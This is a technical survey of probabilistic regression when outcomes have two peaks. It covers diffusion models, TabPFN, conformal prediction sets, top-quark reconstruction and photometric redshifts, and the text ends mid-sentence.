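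Like CARD, GCDS generates samples without assuming a shape for the distribution. It had the worst QICE of the five methods on Boston, Concrete, Energy and Kin8nm, and its 95% intervals on Boston contained only 31% of outcomes. This flexibility alone therefore does not explain CARD's results.

Of the three measures, only QICE could show a benefit from modelling several peaks, and CARD has a large advantage on it for Naval, Protein and Year. But CARD could have gained the same advantage by capturing skew, or changes in spread that the rival models missed. A direct test would train CARD's network for equally long with a single normal distribution as its output, then compare the two versions using a strictly proper score that is sensitive to the distribution's shape.

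### Later versions of diffusion regression

Han and Zhou replaced CARD's noise network with 1,000 decision trees, one for each step. Each tree predicts the original outcome. They trained the trees in sequence so that each would learn from noisy values like those it receives during prediction. They tested this on two datasets of mostly categorical data, such as the type of a car part, which trees handle well. On a manufacturing dataset, QICE fell from 6.4% with CARD to 1.1%, and on a larger insurance dataset it fell from 3.2% to 0.3%. RMSE improved too. But on the ten UCI datasets, CARD ranked in the top two slightly more often than the trees on every measure. The best model depended on the covariates as well as on the shape of the outcome.

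*Improved Probabilistic Regression Using Diffusion Models* (Kneissl, Bülte and colleagues, 2025) changes what the network predicts at each step. CARD's network predicts only the average noise. This works with many small steps, because each backward step is then close to normal with a known variance. With fewer, larger steps, that approximation can fail. If a model went from almost pure noise to a hormone level in one step, the correct answer would be a distribution with two peaks, but predicting only the average would give about 16.

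Their network therefore predicts a whole distribution for the noise. It can be one normal distribution with a learned variance, or a mixture,

q(ε | yₜ, x) = Σₖ πₖ N(ε; μₖ, σₖ²),

which amounts to a mixture density network inside every step. Training uses a strictly proper score such as CRPS instead of squared error. Both versions still allow exact sampling of the next value. An earlier method that represents the noise distribution by samples is more flexible but makes training 1.3 to 7 times slower.

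They compared these versions with CARD on eight of the UCI datasets. Changing to one normal distribution improved CRPS by 3% to 29% on seven of them, with a tie on the eighth. The mixture improved CRPS over the single normal by at most 4% on any dataset, and was 11% worse on the yacht data. The average ranks for CRPS were 1.6 for the mixture, 2.1 for the normal and 3.9 for CARD.

CRPS is a better basis for comparison than a log loss from a fitted normal distribution, because it takes account of the full set of samples. Still, the small difference between the mixture and the normal is little evidence of how many peaks the outcomes have, because every method in this comparison could produce several. Even CARD, with the simplest noise model, can do so over many steps.

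Kneissl and colleagues also predicted whole fields of values, such as surface temperatures six hours ahead. For the temperatures, the mixture improved CRPS from 0.40 to 0.35, but its 95% intervals contained 83% of outcomes, compared with 97% for the standard diffusion model, so a better CRPS did not guarantee accurate intervals. On two simulated physical systems, the mixture's 95% intervals contained almost every outcome. Kneissl and colleagues found that the best version varied between tasks, and they have no rule for choosing one in advance.

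### TabPFN: a probability for each range

TabPFN is a neural network trained in advance on synthetic datasets. A user gives it a table with known outcomes, and it predicts new outcomes without further training on that table. Prior Labs describes its regression method as a form of classification. The outcome's range has fixed borders b₁, b₂, … that divide it into buckets. The network outputs a score for each bucket, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities pₖ. Within a bucket, every value is equally likely, so the density is

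q(y | x) = pₖ / (bₖ₊₁ − bₖ) for y between bₖ and bₖ₊₁.

A two-peaked forecast has high probabilities in two separate groups of buckets. Nobody has to choose the number of peaks. One pass through the network gives the whole distribution, whereas CARD needs a million evaluations to draw 1,000 samples. The density is also explicit, so log loss can be computed without fitting a normal distribution. The Google method CR-VBLL uses the same format with 40 buckets, but it needs training on each dataset.

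Using buckets discards detail within each one. For the hormone data, buckets one unit wide would add only about 0.04 nats to the log loss of a perfect forecast, compared with the 0.72 nats lost by using a single bell curve. The loss would be greater for peaks much narrower than a bucket.

Prior Labs fixed the bucket borders before training, using quantiles of the synthetic outcomes, so the borders are close together where those outcomes are common and far apart in the tails. For a new table, TabPFN only shifts and stretches the borders to match the mean and standard deviation of that table's outcomes. A few extreme values could therefore widen all the buckets and make it harder to separate two nearby peaks.

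The format also suits a single outcome better than many related ones. With ten buckets for each of six outcomes, the joint distribution would have a million combinations. Diffusion models avoid this by generating all the outcomes together, which is how they can produce images and weather maps.

Prior Labs illustrates the method with a toy problem where the outcome distribution has two peaks at some inputs, but its guide includes no CRPS or log loss on real data. A high rank on TabArena or TALENT would not show that the predicted distributions are accurate either, because both benchmarks rely mainly on RMSE and R², which score point predictions. Prior Labs recommends checking calibration on held-out data before relying on the intervals, and warns that TabPFN does not automatically flag inputs far outside the training range.

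### Reading one number from two peaks

By default, TabPFN's prediction function returns the mean of the predicted distribution, for compatibility with other software, so a user may not see two peaks even when the model predicts them correctly. Users have to request the full distribution separately. Prior Labs warns that with two peaks the mean "falls between modes and may be a low-probability outcome", and in its toy example the mean lies in the empty space between the peaks.

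The guide suggests the median as an alternative when several peaks are likely, because in the toy example it moves to the larger peak. This works only when one peak is clearly larger. For the equal hormone groups, the median is 16, the same as the mean. If the lower group makes up 51% of people, the median is 14.1, and at 49% it is 17.9. Both values are on the edge of a group, where there are few people. A small error in the predicted weights can move the median from one to the other.

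Prior Labs also cautions that the mean, median and mode can all mislead when there are several peaks, and recommends keeping the full distribution in such cases. An interval between two quantiles can also mislead. For the equal groups, the central 80% interval of the true distribution runs from 11.2 to 20.8, so even a perfect forecast would give an interval that includes the whole gap.

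## Intervals with a coverage guarantee: conformal prediction on bimodal data

Conformal prediction adjusts a model's intervals until they contain a chosen share of outcomes, such as 90%. It works with any model, even a badly wrong one. *A first application of split conformal prediction for dose prediction* (2026) applies it to radiotherapy planning. The guarantee covers only how often the intervals contain the outcome. Their length, their shape and the people whose outcomes they miss depend on how the user chooses to measure error.

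### The procedure and its guarantee

Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates (2024), in *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, a textbook, describe the most common version, split conformal prediction. To miss at most a share α of outcomes:

1. Fit the model on part of the data and hold out the other n cases.
2. Choose a score s(x, y) that is large when the outcome y fits badly with the model's prediction at x. The usual choice is the absolute error, |y − f(x)|. Compute it for every held-out case.
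3. Sort the scores and let q be the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input x, predict the set of all values y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

With 99 held-out cases and a 90% target, q is the 90th smallest score. If the score is the absolute error, the set is f(x) ± q.

The set contains the new outcome with probability at least 1 − α if the held-out cases and the new case are exchangeable, which means that every order of them is equally likely. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable. The new score is then equally likely to have any rank among the n + 1 scores, so it is at most q with probability at least k/(n + 1), which is at least 1 − α. The guarantee does not depend on how accurately f predicts.

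This probability is an average over new cases and over possible held-out samples. With 99 held-out cases, the true coverage for a particular q typically differs from 90% by about 3 percentage points. With fewer than nine held-out cases, k is larger than n and the method has to return every possible value.

### Intervals for the hormone data

In the invented hormone data, the two groups have levels centred on 12 and 20, each with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose the held-out sample is large enough that sampling error is negligible.

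If the groups are equally common, the model predicts 16, and 90% of the absolute errors are below 5.3. The conformal interval is therefore 10.7 to 21.3. The range from 14 to 18 makes up 38% of its length but contains only 2% of people. Under the fitted bell curve, the same interval has a stated coverage of 80%, so conformal prediction has corrected the stated coverage without changing the interval's shape. *Uncertainty in Physics and AI* likewise notes that the shape of a conformal interval comes from the underlying model.

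Conformalized quantile regression (CQR) starts from two predicted quantiles and moves both outwards or inwards by the same amount. It doesn't help here, because the true 5% and 95% quantiles are also 10.7 and 21.3.

A density-based score helps only if the model already predicts two peaks. If the score is the negative of the predicted density, the set contains all values whose density is above some threshold. With the correct density, this gives two intervals, 10.4 to 13.6 and 18.4 to 21.6, with a total length of 6.6 instead of 10.6. If the model predicts a single bell curve centred on 16, the density falls steadily with distance from 16, so the score gives the same interval as the absolute error.

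Now suppose group A, centred on 12, makes up 90% of people and group B makes up 10%. Each of the four sets below covers 90% of people overall.

| Score | Set | Total length | Coverage of A | Coverage of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance from the mean | 8.5 to 17.1 | 8.6 | almost 100% | 0.2% |
| CQR | 10.4 to 20.0 | 9.6 | 94% | 50% |
| Negative density | 9.9 to 14.1 and 19.6 to 20.4 | 5.0 | 97% | 30% |
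| Distance from the nearer group centre | 10.4 to 13.6 and 18.4 to 21.6 | 6.6 | 90% | 90% |

The density-based set covers so few people in group B because it is the shortest possible set. Levels near 20 are rarer than levels near 12, so covering each person there adds more length. The set shows that there is a second group, but most of that group's members fall outside it.

The last score in the table, taken from an exercise in the textbook by Angelopoulos and colleagues, is the smaller of the errors from two predictions, f₁ and f₂. It covers both groups equally here only because they have the same spread. If group B's standard deviation were 2, it would cover only 63% of that group.

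The guarantee also fails if the mix of people changes. If a clinic saw equal numbers of patients from each group, the first interval in the table would cover 50% of them, and the density-based set would cover 63%. *Split Conformal Prediction and Non-Exchangeable Data* (2022) extends the method to non-exchangeable data with a weaker guarantee of 1 − α − η, which is useful only if the penalty η is small.

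### Coverage for children and adults

Coverage can also be wrong for groups that the model can identify. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose predictions are right for 95% of patients overall but for none of those under 25. Better coverage of older patients makes up the difference.

The same can happen in the earlier hormone dataset of half children and half adults, even if the model has the correct mean, standard deviation and density for each age. With a 90% target, the results are:

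| Score | Coverage of children | Coverage of adults | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute error | almost 100% | 80% | 9.7 |
| Absolute error ÷ standard deviation | 84% | 96% | 7.2 |
| Negative density | 94% | 86% | 4.8 |
| Density rank | 90% | 90% | 4.9 |

Dividing by the standard deviation reverses the direction of the error. For a bell curve, 90% of outcomes lie within 1.64 standard deviations of the mean, but for the adults' two-peaked distribution they lie within 1.28, so no single multiplier can give exactly 90% coverage for both.

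*CD-split and HPD-split* (Izbicki, Shimizu and Stern, 2020) introduced HPD-split, which uses the density rank as its score. The density rank of an outcome y is the total probability the model gives to values whose predicted density is at least as high as y's. A score of 0.9 means that y is on the edge of the model's 90% highest-density region. If the predicted density is correct, the score is uniform between 0 and 1 at every input, so one threshold works for all inputs.

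The plain density score has a slightly shorter average length but worse coverage of adults. Izbicki and colleagues warn against choosing a method by length alone, and treat coverage at each input as the main goal. An earlier proof showed that coverage of intervals around the mean becomes correct at each input as data accumulate. Izbicki and colleagues point out that the proof assumed an outcome of the form μ(x) + ε, with noise ε symmetric and independent of x. This is the additive-noise model with fixed noise, which is wrong for the hormone data.

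### Density-based sets in practice

HPD-split needs a good density estimate. Izbicki and colleagues simulated four scenarios with 20 covariates, including one scenario with bimodal outcomes, and found that better density estimates generally gave smaller sets and more even coverage. HPD-split did well, but CD-split⁺ did slightly better in all four scenarios. CD-split⁺ is a related but more complicated method that groups inputs whose predicted densities have similar profiles and calibrates each group separately.

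Models such as TabPFN already predict a density, so they need no extra training. Park, Park and Chang (2026), in *Conformal Prediction and Conditional Coverage for Tabular Foundation Models*, apply the density-rank score to TabPFN and to TabICL, a similar model that predicts quantiles. In one test, an unrecorded coin flip moves the outcome 1.2 above or below a sine curve, with a noise standard deviation of 0.15. At a 95% target, the sets had these average lengths:

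| Model | Density-rank sets | CQR intervals |
|---|---|---|
| TabPFN | 1.28 | 2.92 |
| TabICL | 1.48 | 2.94 |
| Best possible | 1.18 | 2.89 |

The last row is calculated from the known distribution. The CQR intervals were almost as short as a single interval can be, so nearly all of the difference in length comes from leaving out the gap. Coverage at individual inputs hardly improved. With TabPFN, it differed from 95% by an average of 1.50 percentage points for the density-rank sets and 1.52 for CQR.

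Across three bimodal tests and both models, the density-rank sets were 15% to 56% shorter than CQR's intervals. But with TabPFN, CQR's intervals were 3% to 9% shorter in five of six tests without separate peaks.

Park and colleagues also tested calibration on real data. TabPFN's own 95% regions covered 91.5% of outcomes in data on journals' citation records, 88.5% for anime ratings and 92.9% for insurance claims. Holding out 1,024 of the 1,536 labelled cases for calibration brought all three to about 95%, but made the regions 17% to 26% longer. In the journal data, they divided the cases into ten groups with similar inputs. Calibration reduced the average coverage error across the groups from 3.7 to 1.7 percentage points, but the error did not fall in three of them. These tests don't show whether the real outcomes have several peaks.

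*Bayesian Conformal Prediction as a Decision Risk Problem* (2026) found a similar gain on another synthetic bimodal problem. At an 80% coverage target, the average length was 4.82 for intervals around the mean, 4.67 for CQR and about 2.07 for density-based sets. However, some new methods still rely on a single peak. For example, a proof in *Fast Conformal Prediction using Conditional Interquantile Intervals* (2026) assumes one.

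### Sets built from samples

Some models, such as CARD, generate samples without giving a density. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2022), in *Probabilistic Conformal Prediction Using Conditional Random Samples*, use the samples directly. For each held-out case, the model draws K possible outcomes, and the score is the distance from the true outcome to the nearest one:

s = min |y − ŷₖ|, over k = 1, …, K.

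For a new case, the model draws K samples and places an interval of radius q around each. Overlapping intervals merge, and the prediction set has gaps where no samples are nearby. The usual coverage guarantee holds even if the model is poor, but the set may then be very wide.

The paper's example is a watch whose brand is unknown. Predicting a price of either $100 to $200 or $1,000 to $1,200 is more informative than predicting $100 to $1,200. A user can always merge the two ranges into a single interval, but cannot recover them from that interval.

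A few unlikely samples can add many small, isolated pieces to the prediction region. If the model provides a density, a filtered version of the method removes the least likely samples first. Wang and colleagues used this version to predict where New York taxi passengers would get out. Its regions had less than a third of the area of those from the best method limited to connected regions. Part of this gain may come from predicting latitude and longitude jointly, since the competing methods predicted them separately.

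The filtered version also gave the smallest sets on seven of nine datasets with a single outcome. Smaller sets sometimes had coverage that varied more across inputs. On one dataset of Facebook comments, CQR's intervals were about 50% longer but covered 88% of outcomes in the worst-covered region of inputs, compared with 85% for the filtered samples.

*A Unified Comparative Study with Generalized Conformity Scores for Multi-Output Conformal Regression* (2025) shows that two existing methods for predicting several outcomes at once produce one connected region even when the distribution has two peaks. The method in *Metric Conformal Prediction via the Conditional Expected Local Radius* (2026) needs only a distance between outcomes, so it can produce prediction sets suited to distributions with several peaks without estimating a density.

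### Regression recast as classification

Guha, Natarajan and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction via Regression-as-Classification*, divide the outcome's range into 50 bins and train a network to give each bin a probability qₖ. Ordinary classification loss gives no credit for putting probability in a bin next to the correct one. Their loss therefore penalises distance from the true outcome:

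Σₖ |y − ŷₖ|ᵖ qₖ − τ × entropy(q),

where ŷₖ is the middle of bin k. The entropy term stops the network from putting all the probability in one bin. The conformal score then uses the bin probabilities as a density.

The exponent p matters for bimodal outcomes. At a given input, the loss is smallest when qₖ is proportional to exp(−E|Y − ŷₖ|ᵖ / τ). With p = 2, this is a bell shape centred on the conditional mean, so the gap between the two modes would get the most probability. Guha and colleagues use p = 0.5 and τ = 0.2. With these values, if the outcome has two narrow, equally likely branches at −1 and 1, a bin at either branch gets about four times the probability of a bin at zero. The predicted probabilities still differ from the true ones, but calibration corrects the overall coverage.

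On a bimodal dataset, the 90% prediction sets from Guha and colleagues' method had an average length of 0.46, compared with 2.14 for conformalized quantile regression (CQR). A simple density estimate gave even shorter sets, averaging 0.35, because the covariates carried no information about the outcome. Across 16 datasets, the new method had the shortest sets on 10. Guha and colleagues used the same settings throughout and expect tuning to improve the weaker results.

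### Limits on coverage for every input

Ideally, a 90% set would cover 90% of outcomes at every input. Barber and colleagues restate a proof that no useful method can guarantee this without assumptions about the data. With continuous inputs, any method with such a guarantee must produce sets of infinite expected length at almost every input. A new case almost never has exactly the same inputs as an earlier one, so the data cannot rule out unusual behaviour at that point. *Conditional predictive inference with L^k-coverage control* (2025) cites similar results for intervals meant to contain the conditional mean or median.

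A weaker goal is to cover at least 1 − α of every subgroup that makes up at least a share δ of the population. One simple method is to raise the overall coverage target to 1 − αδ, because even if all the misses fell in one subgroup of size δ, they would make up at most a share α of it. For 95% coverage of every subgroup that makes up at least 10% of the population, the overall target is 99.5%. Barber and colleagues prove that, in general, no method with this guarantee can produce substantially shorter prediction sets.

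When groups are chosen in advance, Mondrian conformal prediction can guarantee coverage within each one by computing a separate threshold q for each group. In the example of children and adults, this would give 90% coverage in both groups with any of the scores. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026), which studies AI models as graders, uses the method to give each type of task its own interval width. *Conformal Prediction With Conditional Guarantees* (2023) treats the ordinary threshold as a quantile regression with only a constant term, and extends conformal prediction by letting the threshold depend on the inputs.

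Coverage at each input can also become correct as the sample grows, if the distribution changes smoothly with the inputs. *Conditionality principle under unconstrained randomness* (2024) describes the guarantees for finite samples as mathematically less satisfying but promising in practice.

Mondrian prediction cannot use a missing covariate to form its groups. The stricter overall target still works, because it requires only a lower limit on a group's size, not a record of who belongs to it. To cover at least 90% of group B, which makes up 10% of people in the unequal hormone data, the overall target must be 99%. The interval around the mean then runs from 4.3 to 21.3 and covers 90% of group B. The density-based set has a total length of about 9.5 and covers 94% of the group.

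## Reconstructing top quarks: the most accurate model gives the wrong spectrum

Many particle-physics measurements produce a spectrum, which is a histogram of one quantity over many thousands of collisions. Physicists compare the spectrum's shape with theory, so the prediction for any single collision matters little. Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues (2026) show in *Pointwise Metrics Mislead* that the model with the lowest squared error on individual collisions can produce a badly distorted spectrum.

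### Two particles that escape

The top quark is the heaviest known elementary particle. The Large Hadron Collider produces top quarks mainly in pairs, a quark and its antiquark, and each decays almost at once into a W boson and a bottom quark. In about a tenth of pairs, each W boson then decays into a charged lepton, such as an electron, and a neutrino. The detector records the charged leptons and the jets (sprays of particles) from the bottom quarks, but the neutrinos pass through undetected.

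The two neutrinos' momenta have three components each, so there are six unknowns. Momentum perpendicular to the beam must balance, so the perpendicular momentum missing from the detected particles is the neutrinos' combined share. That gives two equations, and the known masses of the two top quarks and two W bosons give four more. *Kinematic Reconstruction of Top-Quark Pairs Using Analytical and Machine-Learning Methods* (Aushev, Spitsyn and colleagues, 2026) explains that these six equations can have up to four solutions. It is also unclear which jet belongs to which top quark, and measurement errors can leave the equations with no solution.

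The neutrinos' momenta are therefore a missing covariate that nobody can record. CMS, one of the collider's large experiments, normally solves the equations and, if there are several solutions, takes the one that gives the pair the lowest mass. *ML-Based Kinematic Top Quark Reconstruction in Dileptonic Decays* (Baattrup, Grohsjean and colleagues, 2026) warns that such methods are biased, particularly near the threshold, the lowest energy at which a pair can form.

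### Why the spectrum is too narrow

Let z be the quantity of interest, such as the mass of the pair, and x everything the detector recorded. A model trained on squared error predicts the conditional mean E[z | x]. By the law of total variance,

Var(z) = E[Var(z | x)] + Var(E[z | x]).

The left side is the variance of the true spectrum, and the last term is the variance of the predictions. The histogram of predictions therefore has a smaller variance than the true spectrum whenever x leaves some uncertainty about z. The formula does not depend on the number of events, so more data make the histogram smoother but not wider.

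In the invented hormone data for children and adults, for example, the best predictions are 12 for every child and 16 for every adult. These predictions have a standard deviation of 2, while the true levels have a standard deviation of 3.6.

One broad peak at each input is enough to cause the narrowing. Several peaks usually make it worse, because the distance between them adds to the variance that the predictions leave out.

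Baattrup and colleagues extend the claim to models trained on absolute error, which predict the conditional median, but their proof covers only the mean. The extension isn't true in general. Suppose half of all patients have a level of 20 with probability 60% and 16 otherwise, and the other half have a level of 12 with probability 60% and 16 otherwise. The medians are 20 and 12, with a standard deviation of 4, but the true levels have a standard deviation of 3.1, so the histogram of medians is too wide.

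### A test with a known answer

For their first test, Baattrup and colleagues drew z uniformly between −5 and 5 and set x to z² plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. They trained the models on 50,000 examples to recover z from x. Since x carries no information about the sign of z, √x and −√x are equally likely.

One of the models was a normalizing flow. It draws a number u from a standard normal distribution and passes it through an invertible function g, which depends on x, to get z = g(u; x). The density of z is then

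q(z | x) = N(u; 0, 1) · |du/dz|.

The factor |du/dz| is small where g stretches an interval, since stretching spreads the same probability over a wider range. g can produce two peaks by being almost flat at each branch and very steep between them, so that few samples fall in the gap. The density is exact, so the flow can train directly on log loss. Flows can also model several quantities at once, and *Reconstruction of angular correlations* (2025) credits them with preserving the relationships between those quantities.

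To score the spectrum, Baattrup and colleagues divided the range of z into 50 bins and computed

χ² = Σ (predicted count − true count)² / true count.

Models that predict a distribution contribute one random sample per event. The paper gives 49 as the expected score of a perfect model. The results for 10,000 test events were:

| Model | RMSE | CRPS | χ² | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
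| Plain regression | 2.88 | 2.487 | 434,000 | – |
| Regression with histogram penalty | 2.96 | 2.587 | 28,300 | – |
| Normal, input-dependent noise | 4.05 | 1.509 | 5,400 | 0.0057 |
| Mixture density network | 4.06 | 1.286 | 61 | 0.0109 |
| Normalizing flow | 4.09 | 1.285 | 53 | 0.0117 |
| Average of the flow's samples | 2.88 | 2.486 | 182,000 | – |

Plain regression has the lowest RMSE, but it predicts about zero for every event. Its spectrum is almost as bad as possible, since χ² would be about 490,000 if all 10,000 predictions fell in a single bin. The flow's RMSE is higher by a factor of about √2, as expected for random samples from the correct distribution. Averaging the flow's samples for each event brings the RMSE back down to 2.88 but ruins the spectrum.

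With only two bell curves, the mixture network did as well as the flow, so the improvement came from allowing a second peak. However, the network often collapsed into a single curve when its starting values were random, so Baattrup and colleagues had to start the two centres at +1 and −1.

The calibration error is the average gap between stated and actual coverage over all levels. The single bell curve had the smallest error, but its 90% prediction sets spanned more than half of the possible range. The sets from the mixture and the flow were a few times narrower, with one piece around each branch. The single bell curve also covered too many events at small x and too few at large x. Without the noise, its 90% sets would contain exactly the events with z between −4.5 and 4.5.

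We can learn little about the models from their calibration scores in any case, because Baattrup and colleagues measured coverage after a conformal adjustment on 1,000 held-out events. This adjustment gives correct coverage for any model, apart from random variation. With 1,000 events for calibration and 9,000 for testing, chance alone produces an average error of about 0.010. All three scores are close to that, so the single bell probably scored best by luck.

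### Simulated top quarks

The second test used about 950,000 simulated collisions from a public dataset created for *ν²-Flows* (2023), an earlier flow for reconstructing neutrinos. Baattrup and colleagues compared an analytic solver, two regression models and two flows, one discrete and one continuous. The regression models were transformers, the type of network used in language models, and predicted the momenta of both top quarks. One was trained on squared error alone, and the other on squared error plus a penalty on the histogram. The discrete flow applies a fixed series of invertible functions, while the continuous flow moves each sample gradually and is trained by flow matching.

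The main results concern an angle between a lepton and the top antiquark, which helps show how the spins of the two quarks are related. The angle's distribution for a single event often has several peaks. The paper's target for χ² is 99.

| Method | RMSE | CRPS | χ² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Analytic solver | 1.740 | 1.036 | 462 |
| Transformer, squared error | 1.506 | 0.943 | 14,901 |
| Transformer with histogram penalty | 1.517 | 0.950 | 11,015 |
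| Discrete flow | 1.780 | 0.552 | 262 |
| Continuous flow | 1.816 | 0.566 | 224 |
| Average of the discrete flow's samples | 1.264 | 0.870 | 31,950 |

Of the five methods, the plain transformer has the lowest squared error and the discrete flow has the best CRPS. Even the old analytic solver gives a far better spectrum than either transformer, because it selects one solution instead of averaging several.

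The target of 99 is too strict for the flows because it treats the true counts as exact, when they also vary by chance. For a quantity that the measurements barely constrain, even a perfect model would score about 198. The flows' spectra are therefore closer to perfect than the table suggests, and the difference between 224 and 262 could easily be due to chance.

In the last row, averaging the flow's sampled angles gives a lower RMSE than the transformer, even though the transformer was trained on squared error. This is because the transformer predicts average momenta, and the angle computed from average momenta is not the average angle. The same flow can therefore provide both the best single guess for an event (the average) and a good spectrum (one sample per event), although no single number per event does both.

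The reversal also appeared for the mass of the pair, where the transformer had a lower RMSE than the discrete flow, 95 GeV (a unit of energy also used for mass and momentum) against 148 GeV, but a higher CRPS, 69 against 38. The reversal was less clear for the pair's sideways momentum, where the analytic solver had a lower RMSE than the transformer, 34 GeV against 37 GeV.

Baattrup and colleagues trained each architecture only once, on a modest dataset and without exhaustive tuning, so the exact scores could change. As a partial check, they trained four versions of the discrete flow that differed in how the code computed the density. Their CRPS for the angle averaged 0.543, with a standard deviation of 0.004, so differences of this kind are very unlikely to explain the gap to the transformer.

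### Why a penalty on the histogram does not repair single events

Like the penalty in *Beyond the Mean*, this one compares predictions with true values across a whole training batch. For the pair's sideways momentum, which mostly has a single peak for each event, it reduced χ² from 7,189 to 651, about as good as the flows. It made little difference for the angle.

That comparison is slightly unfair, since the penalty applied only to the pair's mass and sideways momentum. But Baattrup and colleagues tried several settings of a penalty on the angle itself, and the penalty hardly fell during training while the squared error kept falling.

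Matching the true histogram conflicts with minimizing squared error. In the synthetic test, matching it would mean guessing between √x and −√x, which doubles the expected squared error.

CRPS would not improve either. For a single prediction, CRPS is the absolute error, and every point between two equally likely values has the same average distance from the outcome. Without noise, always predicting zero and always guessing a branch would both score 2.5 in the synthetic test, while a forecast with both peaks would score 1.25. The penalty can change which value the network predicts for an event, but the network still gives only one value where two are needed.

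### A puzzling difference between the two flows

The flows had almost the same CRPS but very different calibration errors, 0.024 for the discrete flow and 0.089 for the continuous one. The continuous flow's sets contained too few true values throughout. Baattrup and colleagues suggest this may be because the continuous flow computes its density only approximately, or because it trains with flow matching instead of the log loss used for the calibration check. Both flows did worse when the pair's sideways momentum was above about 450 GeV, where training data were sparse.

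These explanations do not fit the method the paper describes. That method again uses a conformal adjustment on 1,000 test events, which should correct the coverage even if the density is wrong. Chance would explain an error of about 0.01, but not 0.089. Perhaps the calibration events differed systematically from the rest, or the code built the sets differently from the paper's description. Until someone resolves this, the result is weak evidence that discrete flows give more trustworthy uncertainty than continuous ones.

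### How CMS corrects the spectrum

CMS uses regression for these events. *Measurement of the top quark pole mass using tt̄+jet events* (2022) used a network to estimate a quantity related to the mass of the top pair plus one jet. The network's estimates had a correlation of 0.87 with the true values, compared with 0.78 and 0.84 for two analytic methods. The transformer with the histogram penalty follows a more recent CMS model, which Yao describes in *Enhanced reconstruction of dileptonic top quark-antiquark events using supervised machine learning methods*. That CMS model improves resolution by 30% on average over the usual analytic method.

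However, physicists usually do not treat the histogram of predictions as the final spectrum. They correct it by unfolding. From simulation, they estimate a response matrix A, whose entry Aᵢⱼ is the probability that an event truly in bin j has a prediction in bin i. If t is the true spectrum, the expected histogram of predictions is

r = A t,

and unfolding solves this equation for t.

For example, suppose there are two bins and 30% of the events in each end up in the other. A true split of 80/20 then appears as 62/38. Unfolding recovers 80/20, but a random error of 1 percentage point in the observed split becomes 2.5 points in the result. If the model gives the same prediction for every event, as the regression did in the synthetic test, all the columns of A are identical and unfolding is impossible.

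Unfolding can therefore remove the bias, but it cannot restore information that the predictions have lost. *Measurement of the dineutrino system kinematic variables* (CMS Collaboration, 2025) tested unfolding on the neutrinos' combined sideways momentum. The researchers trained their network on simulated events weighted so that all values up to 500 GeV were equally common, which reduces the pull towards typical values. They then unfolded artificial data with distorted spectra. In one test, they added hypothetical new particles at ten times the predicted rate, and unfolding recovered the altered spectrum even though the response matrix came from ordinary events. This is good evidence that regression followed by unfolding can detect a spectrum unlike the simulated one.

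Aushev and colleagues cite Baattrup and colleagues on this bias but still prefer regression. In simulated CMS data, their network overestimated the pair's mass by about 40 GeV near the threshold and underestimated it by about 100 GeV for masses around 800 GeV. They argue that the response matrix accounts for this bias, provided the analysis includes an uncertainty for the shape of the simulated spectrum.

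They also measured how much unfolding could amplify errors, using the condition number of A, which is 2.5 in the two-bin example. It was 39 for a standard analytic method, 9.4 for a flow and 8.5 for a regression network trained on absolute error. With slightly fewer inputs, the regression network's condition number was 8.9 when trained on absolute error and 11.0 when trained on squared error. *Applying Normalizing Flows for spin correlations reconstruction* (2025) similarly found that a simple network could compete with flows on events with two leptons, although it did worse when only one top quark was present.

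But Aushev and colleagues averaged 64 samples from the flow for each event, which discards the shape of its distribution. They acknowledge that their scores do not reflect the flow's main potential advantage. Their result supports regression over an averaged flow for measuring the pair's mass, but it leaves open whether regression is better for a quantity like the angle, where averaging can put most predictions between the peaks.

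Flows need a correction too, because their samples depend on the spectrum in the training data. Suppose we train a flow on hormone data with two equal groups and then use it to predict levels at a clinic where 90% of patients belong to group A. Without each patient's group as an input, the flow would still draw half of its samples from each group. The χ² test cannot detect this problem when the training and test events come from the same simulation, as they did in both of the paper's tests. Baattrup and colleagues used one event generator and a simplified detector simulation for the top quarks, and they say the models need tests on full simulations or real collisions before an experiment uses them.

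## Estimating galaxy distances: good calibration from a model that ignores its inputs

The expansion of the universe stretches light as it travels. If a galaxy has redshift z, every wavelength is 1 + z times as long on arrival as when it left, and a higher redshift means a more distant galaxy. Astronomers can measure redshift precisely by splitting the light into a spectrum, but that takes too much telescope time for billions of galaxies. For most galaxies they estimate a photometric redshift from the brightness in a few broad colour bands. The full spectrum is then a missing covariate, and the same colours can fit two very different redshifts.

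### Why near and distant galaxies can look alike

A galaxy's spectrum contains breaks, wavelengths below which the brightness drops sharply. Hydrogen in stars causes the Balmer break, near 365 nanometres. Hydrogen gas in and between galaxies causes the Lyman break, which in distant galaxies begins at about 122 nanometres. The Balmer break of a galaxy at redshift 0.2 and the Lyman break of a galaxy at redshift 2.6 both reach Earth at about 438 nanometres. Either galaxy therefore looks faint in the bluest band and brighter in the others. The remaining colours and the overall brightness help to distinguish the two redshifts, but for faint galaxies these measurements are often too noisy.

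*Enhancing Photometric Redshift Estimation for LSST with a Hybrid LSTM-Mixture Density Network* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows a galaxy for which the network predicted one redshift peak near 0.8 and another near 2.2. The mean lay between the peaks, where the predicted density was almost zero, and the true redshift was in the smaller peak.

Astronomers have known about this problem for years. Polsterer, D'Isanto and Gieseke (2016), in *Uncertain Photometric Redshifts*, warned against judging a predicted distribution by its mean. They also criticised a common way of counting outliers, which adds up all the predicted probability far from the true redshift. This method treats a forecast with two equal peaks as half wrong even when one peak is exactly right. They proposed counting a galaxy as an outlier only if the forecast gave its true redshift a very low probability density.

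### Twelve methods, one of them a control

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile was built to survey billions of galaxies in six colour bands over ten years. In preparation, *Evaluation of probabilistic photometric redshift estimation approaches for The Rubin Observatory* (Schmidt, Malz and colleagues, 2021) compared twelve methods on simulated galaxies. Each method received 44,404 training galaxies with known redshifts or, if it works by fitting template spectra, a matching library of templates. It then predicted a redshift distribution for each of 399,356 test galaxies. Conditions were ideal because the training galaxies were a random sample of the same population as the test galaxies.

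One of the twelve, trainZ, was a control that no survey would use. It ignores all the measurements and gives every galaxy the same distribution, the histogram of redshifts in the training set. Let G be the cumulative version of that histogram. The true redshift Z of a random test galaxy comes from the same population, so

P(G(Z) ≤ α) = α for every α between 0 and 1,

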